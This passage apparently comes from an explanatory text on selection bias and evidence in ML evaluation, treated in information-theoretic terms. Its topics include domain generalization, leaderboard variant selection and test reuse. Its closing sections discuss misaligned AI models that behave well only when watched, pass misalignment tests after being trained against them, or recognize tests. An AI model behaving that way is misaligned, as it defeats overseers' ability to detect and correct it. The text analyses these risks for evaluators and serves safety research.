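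Each method has settings that somebody must choose, so the rule for choosing them matters. One common rule uses held-out data from the training domains. Another, called oracle selection, uses labeled data from the test domain, which would not be available in a real deployment. Picking one of 20 configurations this way can use up to log2(20), or about 4.3, bits of information about the test domain. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that DomainBed's creators recommended that researchers disclose oracle selection. It also found that versions of a model with high accuracy on the training domains' held-out data often did poorly on the test domain, and it attributed much of this to misleading features in the held-out data.

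The table gives average accuracies on two DomainBed datasets. Each average covers runs that train on all domains but one and test on the remaining one. VLCS contains photographs from four collections, and PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The VLCS results come from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) and use held-out training data to select models. The PACS results come from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

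| Method | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.5% | 83.8% |
| IRM | 78.5% | 81.1% |
| CORAL | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| GroupDRO | 76.7% | not listed |
| Fishr | not listed | 85.5% |
| SAGM | not listed | 86.4% |

On VLCS, the best of these methods beat ordinary training by 1.3 points. On PACS, IRM did worse than ordinary training, while two newer methods, Fishr and SAGM, did better by 1.7 and 2.6 points. Differences this small are hard to interpret because the results for ordinary training vary. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports 85.5% for ordinary training on PACS, 1.7 points higher than the figure in the table.

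Later comparisons had mixed results. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that, with oracle selection, Fishr and the related method Fish beat ordinary training on the harder datasets. CORAL failed to detect the misleading color in Colored MNIST, which the paper attributes to matching features across domains without considering their labels. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents a causal method that beat its rivals by about two to four points on three datasets when all the methods used the same frozen network to extract features. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, the method scored 95.0% on the photographs in PACS, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for IRM.

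Pretraining complicates the comparison further, because a network pretrained on millions of photographs may already have learned a good deal about a test domain that is supposed to be new. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes DomainBed's protocol for leaving the use of pretrained weights unsettled and for testing on only one domain at a time.

Ordinary training also gets some of the benefit of multiple environments. If the ruler fails completely in one of three training clinics, a classifier that relies on it makes mistakes there, and training discourages its use. A special method can help more when a misleading feature remains partly useful in every training environment, as color does in Colored MNIST. In such cases, held-out data from those environments can also favor the wrong model.

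### Clinicians' expectations in a prostate cancer model

People can sometimes say how a prediction should change when one property changes, even if they can't say what the prediction should be. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used such expectations to check and correct a model that predicts whether a patient will survive ten years after prostate cancer treatment. They had records of 85,432 patients, with 23 features each.

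The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. After discussing the answers with a clinical colleague, they settled on nine features for which an increase should never raise the predicted chance of survival. The features were age, other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, the level of PSA (a protein in the blood), and two grades of how abnormal the cancer cells look.

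They then trained a model made of many decision trees on 68,345 patients. To check a feature, they set it to the same value for every test patient, left the other features unchanged, and averaged the predictions. They repeated this for each possible value to trace a curve. The curves for tumor stage, PSA and one of the cell grades should have fallen steadily, but they rose in places, including ranges with plenty of training data. This check can create unrealistic patients, because changing a tumor's stage alone may contradict the rest of the record.

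The model was then retrained with a rule that none of the nine features could raise predicted survival. This made the curves behave as the clinicians expected, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Both models had an AUC of 0.77, meaning each gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher score than a randomly chosen non-survivor 77% of the time. In repeated runs with smaller training sets, the constrained model did better than the original with 100 or 200 patients and about equally well with more. All the test patients came from the same database, so the study can't show whether the constraints would improve accuracy in a different population.

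Forcing the effects of the nine features to run in the opposite direction made the model significantly worse at every training size, so the data already contained evidence about their overall direction. The data left open whether survival could rise over short stretches of a curve that mostly fell, and the clinicians' expectations helped with that question.

Clinicians had much more trouble recognizing the corrected model. In a separate experiment, six of them compared constrained and unconstrained models on 216 patients. For each patient, they saw the five features that contributed most to each model's prediction and picked the prediction they thought was better. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41% to 54%). If choosing the constrained model counts as correct, their choices provided about 0.002 bits per comparison, which is indistinguishable from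 guessing. They were more likely to choose it when the two explanations differed more (p = 0.031), so selecting patients with larger differences might have drawn more information from the same clinicians.

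## Subtracting what is lost by choosing on reused data

Labels from deployment help an evaluator choose a candidate, but the chosen candidate's score on those labels overstates how good it is. A candidate that was lucky on those test items is more likely to be chosen, and its luck won't carry over to new inputs. The average overstatement is called the selection bias.

Russo and Zou designed their theorem for this problem. Let A_i now be candidate i's test score instead of its true accuracy. Then σ measures how much a score would vary across test sets, and I(T; A) is the mutual information between the choice and the chance variation in the scores. The winner's score exceeds its true accuracy by at most σ√(2I) on average. If a dermatologist picks a candidate without seeing any scores, the mutual information is zero and so is the bias. Judgment based on information from outside the scored data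 therefore adds no bias, but each bit that the choice takes from the scores can inflate the winner's score.

Suppose 1,024 classifiers all have a true accuracy of 80%, make their mistakes independently, and take the same test of 1,000 items. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of the 1,024 scores averages about 84%, so the winner's score is inflated by about 4 points. Picking the winner takes log2(1,024) = 10 bits from the scores, and the theorem's limit on the inflation for 10 bits is 4.7 points.

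### How an honest analyst mixes the two

Most people who choose a classifier use both their own knowledge and the scores, and the order in which they use them affects the bias. The table shows four ways to choose from this pool, assuming that the analyst's inspection is unrelated to luck on the test.

| How the analyst chooses | Bits from the scores | Average inflation (points) | Limit from the theorem (points) |
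|---|---|---|---|
| By inspection alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection leaves 16, then the best score wins | 4 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| The 16 best scores go through, then inspection picks one | 6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| By score alone | 10 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

The two middle rows both narrow the pool by ten bits, but inspecting first leaves less of the work to the scores.

Russo and Zou describe two analysts, Alice and Bob, who look for genes related to weight loss in data on 1,000 people, with 2,000 genes and three possible measures of weight change. Alice decides in advance which weight change to study and reports the gene with the highest correlation, a choice that carries at most log2(2,000), or 11, bits. Bob looks at the data first. He picks the time period in which average gene activity jumped, drops the half of the genes that are never very active, and reports the best of the remaining 1,000. He could have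 reported any of 6,000 correlations, so his choice carries at most 12.6 bits. But if his first two steps are unrelated to the noise in the correlations, they add no bits, and only the last step counts, which carries at most 10. Bob's analysis may then be less biased than Alice's, even though hers looks more disciplined.

A choice can depend entirely on the data without causing bias. For independent, normally distributed measurements, the sample average is independent of the sample variance, so an analyst who picks the quantity with the largest sample variance and reports its average introduces no bias.

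Selection also weakens the evidence that a high score provides. Suppose a good candidate always reaches a certain score and a bad one reaches it one time in 4,096. For a candidate chosen in advance, reaching the score is 12 bits of evidence that it is good. But among 1,024 bad candidates with independent errors, at least one reaches the score 22% of the time. Finding such a score somewhere in the pool is therefore only 2.2 bits of evidence that the pool contains a good candidate, nearly ten bits less than for the candidate chosen in advance.

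### Why the inflation is usually smaller

Luck has the most influence when all the candidates are equally good. In another of Russo and Zou's examples, one of 1,000 quantities has a higher true value than the rest, and the analyst picks the largest measurement. As the lead grows, the analyst picks that quantity more often, so the choice depends less on luck. With no lead, the choice carries 10 bits and the inflation is 3.2 standard deviations. With a lead of four standard deviations, the analyst picks the best quantity 76% of the time, the choice carries 3.1 bits, and the inflation falls to 1.1 standard deviations. On a 1,000-item test, the inflation would be about 1.4 points instead of 4.

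Similarity among the candidates also reduces the inflation. When two classifiers fail on the same items, an unusually hard test lowers both scores and doesn't affect which one wins. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their errors had been independent, this would have been 62%.

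For equally accurate candidates that are all similar to the same degree, the inflation shrinks by a factor of

√(share of items that exactly one of two candidates gets right / the same share if errors were independent).

If the 1,024 classifiers at 80% agreed as often as the ImageNet models did, the factor would be √(0.15/0.32), or 0.68, and the inflation would fall from 4.1 points to 2.8.

Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models, all chosen before anyone saw the results, could be tested on the same 50,000 images with a 95% chance that every model's score is within one percentage point of its true accuracy. A standard calculation that ignores similarity between models gives 257,397, or 18 bits of choice. Accounting for similarity gives about four times as many, which adds two bits.

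In the ten-feature pool, both effects are extreme. Suppose someone labels 1,000 phone pictures and each misleading feature causes errors on a separate 4% of them. Every candidate that uses a misleading feature makes all the mistakes of the good candidates plus some of its own. The 16 good candidates tie for first place on almost any such test, so the choice does not depend on which pictures happened to be sampled, and their score is not inflated.

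Real leaderboards fall between these cases. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks. In February 2026 it had 173 entries, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. If all the entries had been equally good and made independent errors, the top score would have been inflated by about 4.9 points. Xu and colleagues estimated the actual inflation at 0.9 points, which is still larger than seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025.

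Their estimate comes from a bootstrap, which treats the existing tasks as a stand-in for all possible tasks. A program draws a smaller random sample of the tasks, ranks the models on it, and records how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. It averages this excess over thousands of samples, then scales the average down to account for the larger number of tasks in the full test. To check the method, the researchers picked winners on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

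### Asking the test set again and again

So far, each candidate existed before anybody saw a score. In practice, researchers look at the results, build a new classifier and test it on the same data. This adaptive use of a test set can inflate scores far more than picking the best of a fixed pool.

Suppose the labels are random coin flips, so no classifier can be expected to do better than 50% on new items. An analyst tests 1,000 classifiers that also guess at random, on 1,000 items. The best one scores about 55%. The analyst could instead reverse the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all 1,000. Each classifier now agrees with the test labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote scores about 79%. On new items, the vote is right half the time. Choosing the best classifier uses at most 10 bits, while the vote uses up to 1,000, one for each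 decision whether to reverse a classifier.

In general, this kind of strategy can inflate a score by an amount proportional to √(k/n) after k tests on n items, whereas the inflation for a fixed pool of k candidates grows only as √(log(k)/n). In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues pointed out that machine learning researchers may collectively be using something like this strategy when they build on one another's published results.

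Russo and Zou proved that the information an analyst takes from the scores is the sum of the information in each answer, given the earlier ones. An analyst could therefore set a budget in bits and stop when it runs out. Adding random noise to each answer makes the budget last longer. If X is the luck in a score and W is independent, normally distributed noise, the noisy answer reveals

I(X; X + W) = ½ log2(1 + variance of X / variance of W) bits.

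If the added noise is as large as the luck, each answer reveals at most half a bit. Noise three times as large lowers the limit to 0.08 bits but makes each answer much less accurate. In Russo and Zou's model, a suitable schedule of noise keeps the error after k questions proportional to k^(1/4)/√n. After 10,000 questions, k^(1/4) is 10, whereas √k is 100.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout applies this idea to ordinary held-out data. A program compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two scores are close, the analyst sees only the training score and learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ, the analyst sees the holdout score with noise added. Mania and colleagues note that mechanisms of this kind can answer quadratically more questions in the worst case. Ignoring constants, that is roughly a million questions instead of a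 thousand on a test of 1,000 items.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder mechanism, designed for competitions, reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score. Suppose at most five of 1,000 submissions set a record, each by exactly one margin. The contestants then learn only which submissions set a record, which is at most 43 bits in total. An exact score on 1,000 items could reveal up to 10 bits for each submission.

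### What new test sets revealed

Popular benchmarks have stayed useful for comparing models, although by the worst-case formula they should have become useless years ago. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures closely. Famous models' error rates were higher on the new images, by as much as 10 to 15 percentage points according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021). But models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, even though the designers of newer models had more time to adapt to the old tests. Models that predated ImageNet, and so couldn't have adapted to it, showed a similar drop in accuracy. Recht's team therefore attributed the drop mainly to small differences in how the old and new test sets were built.

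Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues had cleaner evidence from about 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where the organizers held back test data from the same source as the reused test sets. They found little sign of substantial overfitting to those sets.

Similarity among models is only one possible reason. Researchers may also ignore submissions that don't improve on the best result, much as the Ladder does, or make little use of results more than a year or two old. Arora and Zhang considered the second explanation interesting but probably untestable. They wanted a bound that somebody could calculate for one model without knowing how many others people had tried.

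### Describing a model to Rip van Winkle

Arora and Zhang's method measures how much information a model could contain about the test set. They imagine a referee who, like Rip van Winkle, has been asleep since the test set was created. The referee knows everything that was known to science at that time, but nothing discovered since. A researcher has to send this referee instructions for reproducing the model's result. The model's description length is the length, in bits, of the shortest instructions that would be enough.

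The referee must know everything that was known before the test set existed, so that the description can be short. "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough, because momentum, a way of smoothing the steps of training, was familiar before ImageNet. The referee must know nothing discovered since then, because later ideas may have become popular by raising scores on that test set. Batch normalization, a method of rescaling a network's internal signals, came after ImageNet, so the researcher has to explain it, which makes the description longer. Nothing is subtracted for knowledge from before the test set or for the dermatologist's blind choice, because neither could have been influenced by the test data.

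The mathematics resembles the bounds that charge each candidate its code length. At most 2^k models have a description of exactly k bits, and the referee's interpretation of each doesn't depend on the test set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every model that can be described in at most C bits is no more than p*, where p* is the solution of

p* = observed error + √(2 ln 2 · p*(1 − p*) · [k + log2(C/δ)] / N).

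N is the number of test items. The unknown p* appears on both sides because how much chance affects a score depends on the true error rate. Starting with p* = 0.5 on the right and repeatedly substituting the result converges to the solution.

Arora and Zhang counted the bits in three kinds of description:

1. English text costs either 1 bit per character, a rough estimate of the information in technical prose, or 10 bits per word. The second figure comes from a simplified English for aircraft manuals with 875 approved words, since log2(875) is just under 10.
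2. An equation becomes a diagram of variables and operations joined by arrows. Batch normalization has 12 items, so each takes a 4-bit label. The 12 arrows cost 60 bits, and specifying the operations and a constant costs 33 more, for a total of about 100.
3. A network's architecture is a similar diagram of layers. Once the repeated blocks have a definition, the main sequence of layers in ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers, takes only 86 bits.

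The description leaves out the network's millions of trained weights because the referee can train a new copy. Arora and Zhang require the instructions to work for most random starting points. A researcher who needs a particular seed would have to include it, which would add 5.6 bits for one seed out of 50.

They applied the method to two ImageNet models, using the 50,000 validation images, a maximum description length of 5,000 bits and 95% confidence. A model errs if the correct label isn't among its top five guesses. The smaller bit counts apply if the referee already knows AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its developers had worked with the 2010 data and submitted their paper before the 2012 contest began, so its design may be independent of the later test set.

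| Model | Cost of English | Observed error | Bits if AlexNet is known | Bound on true error | Bits if not | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1 bit per character | 4.49% | 426 | 7.39% | 729 | 8.49% |
| ResNet-152 | 10 bits per word | 4.49% | 556 | 7.89% | 1,032 | 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 1 bit per character | 5.29% | 362 | 8.08% | 741 | 9.55% |
| DenseNet-264 | 10 bits per word | 5.29% | 454 | 8.47% | 980 | 10.35% |

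These are upper limits, so the true errors could be very close to the observed ones. Switching between the two estimates of how many bits English text takes changes the bound by up to a point, and assuming the referee knows AlexNet changes it by one to two. The exact description length is unknown, but a needlessly long description only loosens the bound. Leaving out something the referee would need makes the bound invalid, and this is harder to rule out when the referee is imaginary.

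The number of failed attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so a team can try a million designs without loosening the bound, as long as the winning design has a short description. The bound covers only chance in drawing the test set, not differences between test photographs and phone pictures.

Together, the description lengths and Russo and Zou's theorem support Recht's interpretation of the drop in accuracy on new images. For a model with 75% accuracy on 50,000 images, an average inflation of 10 points would require at least 1,900 bits of information from the scores. The longest description in the table is 1,032 bits.

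### The best of many private variants

A description length gives little information about a company that tests many versions of a model in private and publishes only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh and colleagues found that from January to March 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants, all shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10.

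To show that luck alone could raise a model's score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In a simulation, the expected best score also rose with the number of variants, but the paper's figures for the increase are inconsistent. The increase is about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text.

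The organization behind the website, now called Arena, replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a provider that can publish the higher of the two scores still gains. With margins of about ±21 points, taking the better of two identical copies adds 6 points on average, and taking the best of 27 would add about 21 if their errors were independent. In Arena's simulation, taking the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes gained about 11 points. That gain may be smaller because each variant had more votes.

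Arena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* makes a stronger objection, that the paper's simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. Finding a version of a model that is truly better is a benefit of testing. The effect of luck on the score also fades as new users vote on the published model, because the choice didn't depend on their votes. Arena promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

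New votes remove the bias from a model's score, but they don't address the fairness complaint. A provider with many tries can find the best of its variants, while a competitor with a stronger family of models may have submitted only one. Arena said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories and suspected that only some providers knew about the option. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits models to the site.

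New votes also help only if people vote on the model the public can use. Simon Willison, who blogs about software, noted that the Llama 4 model that topped the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta released.

Private testing can affect training as well as selection, because providers collect the users' questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge.

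An outsider who doesn't know how many variants a provider tested can't calculate the correction. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden attempts a provider could have made before the correction cancels out its published lead. That number depends on how similar the variants are. In their examples, 27 related variants raise the required lead as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would, so the choice counts as 2.3 to 4.2 bits instead of the 4.8 bits for 27 independent variants.

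The relevant correlation is between the variants' overall scores, and it can differ greatly from the correlation on individual questions. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 across all questions but 0.46 between overall scores. The overall score weighted two tests equally, and the smaller one, with 1,319 questions, produced 91% of the random variation.

Yang and Chen compared 394 pairs of neighboring models on another leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the provider had tested only one variant, so hidden selection wasn't the main problem for most of the rankings they examined.

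### When another seed could reverse the result

Random seeds also bring luck into claims that one method is better than another. A method might score higher because one of its training runs went unusually well, and a larger test set wouldn't reveal that. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) added this variation to an existing calculation for medical imaging. In the earlier work, Christodoulou and colleagues had estimated that 86% of classification papers and 53% of papers on outlining structures in images claimed superiority when the claim had more than a 5% chance of being false.

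For the outlining tasks, the squared standard error of the difference between methods A and B becomes

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B².

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the methods' scores across images, r is the correlation between those scores, and n is the number of test images. The new terms δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations across seeds. They aren't divided by n, so a larger test set doesn't reduce them. If each is 1 point, the seeds alone contribute a standard error of 1.4 points. A lead would then have to exceed about 2.3 points to have less than a 5% chance of being false, even with unlimited test data.

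In simulations by Sanchez and colleagues with realistic test sizes, the required lead was more than 3 points. For classification with fewer than 300 test cases, even a 6-point lead had more than a 5% chance of being false. The 1-point figure came from studies with at most a few hundred test cases, where reported variation ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. They expect the variation to be smaller on larger datasets. If so, their results overstate the problem for those datasets.

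The extra terms matter for a claim about methods. A hospital choosing between two classifiers it has already trained does not need them, because the seeds are fixed and it only needs to know which of the two is better. But if it trained 50 copies and took the one with the highest score, choosing the seed used up to 5.6 bits. The scores of D'Amour's 50 ResNet-50s on ordinary photographs varied no more than luck would explain, and the best of them would be about 0.25 points above the average.

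### Practical safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to record human judgment before anyone looks at the scores. A dermatologist who writes down which features to distrust, and why, can rule out most of a pool of classifiers without adding bias. The same advice, given after reading a list of the classifiers' mistakes on the test set, might be just as sensible, but nobody could tell how much of it came from the test set.

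The next safeguard is to score the chosen candidate on labels that were not used to choose it. With 1,000 labels, an evaluator could use 500 to choose and 500 to score. The final score would have no selection bias, but its standard error would rise from 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points for a classifier with 80% accuracy. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this for systems that search automatically for better prompts. After the search, the evaluator freezes a shortlist and repeatedly splits a separate set of test items in two. The evaluator uses one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets and the other to score the weighted choice, then averages the results over the splits. The average measures how well the whole selection rule works, which may differ from the performance of a candidate that won once.

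A final test set stays reliable only while its results don't guide further work. A team that has to reuse it learns much less from a pass or fail than from an exact score. If the team submits new classifiers until one passes, with a limit of ten attempts, it can learn at most log2(11), or about 3.5, bits.

When there are too few labels to split, a bootstrap like Xu's can estimate how much to subtract from the winning score. More test items also reduce the inflation, but halving it takes about four times as many. Anyone who claims that a training method is better should train each version with several seeds and report all the runs.

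Public leaderboards also need disclosure rules. Singh and colleagues recommended that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and not allow any to be withdrawn. They also proposed a public limit on private testing, such as three variants per provider at a time. A provider could still test many variants over a year under that limit, so it works only if all the scores stay public.

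## Adding up several checks, including checks for hidden misbehavior

A hospital may have had a dermatologist inspect a classifier, an engineer erase the rulers from some pictures to see whether its answers change, and somebody score it on fresh labels. Weight of evidence puts these findings in a common unit, so the hospital can add them up, as long as each finding counts only for what it adds to the earlier ones.

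### Adding log-odds

For a candidate that has passed k checks,

final log-odds = prior log-odds + w_1 + w_2 + ... + w_k,

where the weight of check i is

w_i = log2 [P(passes i | good, passed the earlier checks) / P(passes i | bad, passed the earlier checks)].

In the ten-feature pool, 16 candidates are good and 1,008 are bad, so the prior odds that a candidate is good are 1 to 63, or −5.98 bits. Suppose a check passes 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. A pass multiplies the odds by 9, which adds 3.17 bits. The table shows what happens when a candidate passes several such checks that are independent among the good candidates and among the bad ones.

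| Checks passed | Log-odds (bits) | Good candidates left | Bad candidates left | Chance that a survivor is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.98 | 16 | 1,008 | 1.6% |
| 1 | −2.81 | 14.4 | 100.8 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 13.0 | 10.1 | 56% |
| 3 | 3.53 | 11.7 | 1.0 | 92% |
| 4 | 6.70 | 10.5 | 0.1 | 99% |

If the second check repeats the first, every candidate that passed the first also passes the second, and the chance stays at 12.5%. This can happen even when the checks look different. If a dermatologist has correctly discarded every candidate that uses the ruler, an engineer who then erases the ruler from the pictures learns nothing new. Erasing the traces of the camera instead would add one bit.

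A failure can count very differently from a pass. If a check passes 99% of good candidates and half of bad ones, a pass adds only 1 bit and a failure subtracts 5.6 bits. Such a check is useful for rejecting candidates, but passing it is only weak evidence that a candidate is good.

An expert's prior counts toward the same sum. The dermatologist's prior raised the good candidates' share from 1/64 to 1/8, which moved the odds from 1/63 to 1/7. That is 3 bits as a ratio of probabilities and 3.17 bits as a ratio of odds, the same as one passed check.

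### Weight of evidence is not average information

The check in the table adds 3.17 bits when a candidate passes, but its verdict on a random candidate carries only 0.038 bits of mutual information. Most candidates are bad and most bad candidates fail, so the usual verdict adds little information. Even a perfect check would supply only 0.116 bits per candidate, the total uncertainty about whether a random candidate is good. In a pool with equal numbers of good and bad candidates, the same imperfect check would carry 0.53 bits on average, and a pass would still add 3.17 bits.

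Only weights of evidence should be added across checks. A crowd worker who picks the better of two newsgroup classifiers 89% of the time supplies half a bit on average, but each choice shifts the odds between those two classifiers by 3 bits. That average, the mutual information, helps an evaluator decide which judge to ask, and the weight of the judge's answer then determines how far the odds should move.

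### Estimating redundancy

Agreement between two checks is a poor guide to how much they overlap. In a sample that is half good and half bad, each of the checks above passes half of the candidates, so unrelated verdicts would agree half the time. Two independent checks of this quality agree 82% of the time, simply because both track quality. To find the overlap, an evaluator has to look at good and bad candidates separately:

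1. Collect candidates whose quality is known, either by labeling deployment data or by deliberately training some good and some bad ones.
2. Run both checks on all of them.
3. Keep the candidates that passed the first check, and find the share that also passed the second, among the good and among the bad.
4. Take log2 of the ratio of those two shares. This is what the second check adds. Its weight when used alone, minus this number, is the redundancy.

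Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 good candidates and 1,000 bad ones, and each check alone passes 900 of the good and 100 of the bad. If 850 good candidates and 50 bad ones pass both checks, the second check adds log2[(850/900)/(50/100)], or 0.92 bits. The other 2.25 of the 3.17 bits it would provide alone are redundant. A member of the ten-feature pool that passes both checks has a 21% chance of being good, compared with 56% if the checks were independent.

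Without data on how the checks overlap, the evaluator can work out the worst case. At least 80% of good candidates must pass both checks and at most 10% of bad ones can, so two passes add at least 3 bits. This minimum is slightly less than one pass adds, because the second check may reject good candidates that passed the first without rejecting any more bad ones.

Supporting a large total takes a large sample of known bad candidates. If none of m such candidates passes the full set of checks, the 95% upper limit on their pass rate is about 3/m, so the data support a weight of about log2(m/3) bits. That is about 5 bits for 100 candidates and about 10 bits for 3,000.

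If all the checks share a blind spot, it limits their combined weight no matter how many checks there are. If one bad candidate in 100 passes every check, the combined weight can't exceed log2(100), or 6.6 bits, and the chance that a survivor from the ten-feature pool is good can't exceed 61%. A single check of a different type would raise both limits if it caught the candidates in the blind spot.

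### Checks for a trait nobody can observe

These calculations require pass rates among candidates known to be good or bad. For skin lesions, biopsies eventually let us measure these rates. They are much harder to measure for misalignment, which means that an AI model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model may behave well whenever people are watching, so good behavior doesn't show that a model is aligned. Nobody has a collection of naturally misaligned models on which to try the tests, either.

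Developers can train misaligned models on purpose and see whether their tests catch them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with such "adversarially-designed training processes" as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. But if accidental misalignment is subtler than the deliberate kind, accidentally misaligned models will pass the tests more often than the deliberately misaligned ones did, and developers who rely on the measured pass rate will give a pass too much weight.

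Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a suspicious reading from a model's internals probably wouldn't convince people to take expensive action, such as withdrawing the model, unless it helped them find bad behavior they could understand. A detector could help by pointing to an input on which the model does something plainly wrong. The essay also warns that a hard enough search might make any model look misaligned. If such a search finds a failure in 90% of misaligned models and 60% of aligned ones, finding a failure adds only 0.58 bits to the case for misalignment.

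### Selecting with a test and training against it

The alignment researcher Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that the value of a misalignment test depends on when developers use it. In his example, developers have a list of training ideas, and a model trained with a random idea has a 10% chance of being aligned. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. However, a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass.

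If developers add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, training may just turn misaligned models that fail into misaligned models that pass. In that case, every model passes, so a pass provides 0 bits of evidence and the chance of alignment stays at about 10%. MacDermott presents this result as likely but not certain, since it depends on the path that training takes.

The developers could instead save the test for the end, throw away any model that fails, and start again with another random idea. The model they keep is then a random draw from the models that pass. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by the factor of 9 gives even odds, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

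MacDermott compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers to translate a sentence is a fairly good test, but it works much less well if a poster has announced the sentence and the prize beforehand, because anyone can then look up the translation.

MacDermott acknowledges that real model selection falls somewhere between these procedures. Engineers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually want the highest score, so the test loses some of its weight through reuse (see the previous section).

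One objection is that aligned models may be rarer and tests weaker than in the example. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass adds one bit and raises the chance to 2%. MacDermott accepts this. Raising it above 50% would take passes on seven independent tests of this strength.

Another objection is that the training ideas may not be independent. The same community thinks of them all, and alignment may be easy enough that most of them work or hard enough that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first run still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first run fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, because the failure was evidence that no idea works. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. Developers who keep retraining until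 a model passes will always end up with one to deploy, and across all the cases it has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as with no test. The count therefore has to include the number of failures before a pass.

A published response to MacDermott argued that training on an imperfect test, or proxy, is sometimes the better choice. By Turing's rule, the odds that a model is aligned after it passes a test are the odds before the test multiplied by the pass rate of aligned models divided by the pass rate of misaligned ones. Training on the proxy tends to lower this ratio, making the test less informative, but it may also raise the odds before the test by making aligned models more likely. The better method is the one with the higher product. In the table, the first two rows follow MacDermott's example and the last two use invented numbers.

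| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Weight of a pass (bits) | Aligned after a pass | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved for the end | 10% | 3.17 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Used in training, with no benefit | 10% | 0 | 10% | 1 |
| Used in training, with some benefit | 25% | 1.58 | 50% | 2.2 |
| Used in training, with a large benefit | 60% | 0 | 60% | 1 |

According to the response, training on a proxy is most promising early on, when a model is too weak to fake a good result and its values may not have settled. It also makes more sense for developers who can't afford to discard many expensive runs. The prostate cancer model in the section on causal checks is a mild example from outside alignment. After its developers built the clinicians' expectations into training, checking the model against those expectations could no longer help choose between versions, but the constraint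 improved the model when training data were scarce.

Training on a badly chosen proxy can make a pass count against a model. Suppose a proxy rewards models for confessing few mistakes. An aligned model with small faults might confess them, while a misaligned model would keep quiet. If 60% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones pass, a pass subtracts 0.58 bits. The response recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas to abandon, instead of drawing from the same list until something passes.

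### When a candidate recognizes the test

A test also loses weight if misaligned models can tell that they are being tested and behave well for that reason. Let r be the share of misaligned models that do this, and suppose the test would otherwise pass 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The weight of a pass is then

w = log2 { 0.9 / [r + (1 − r) × 0.1] }.

The last column of the table starts from MacDermott's 10% share of aligned models.

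| Misaligned models that recognize the test and pass | Weight of a pass (bits) | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.17 | 50% |
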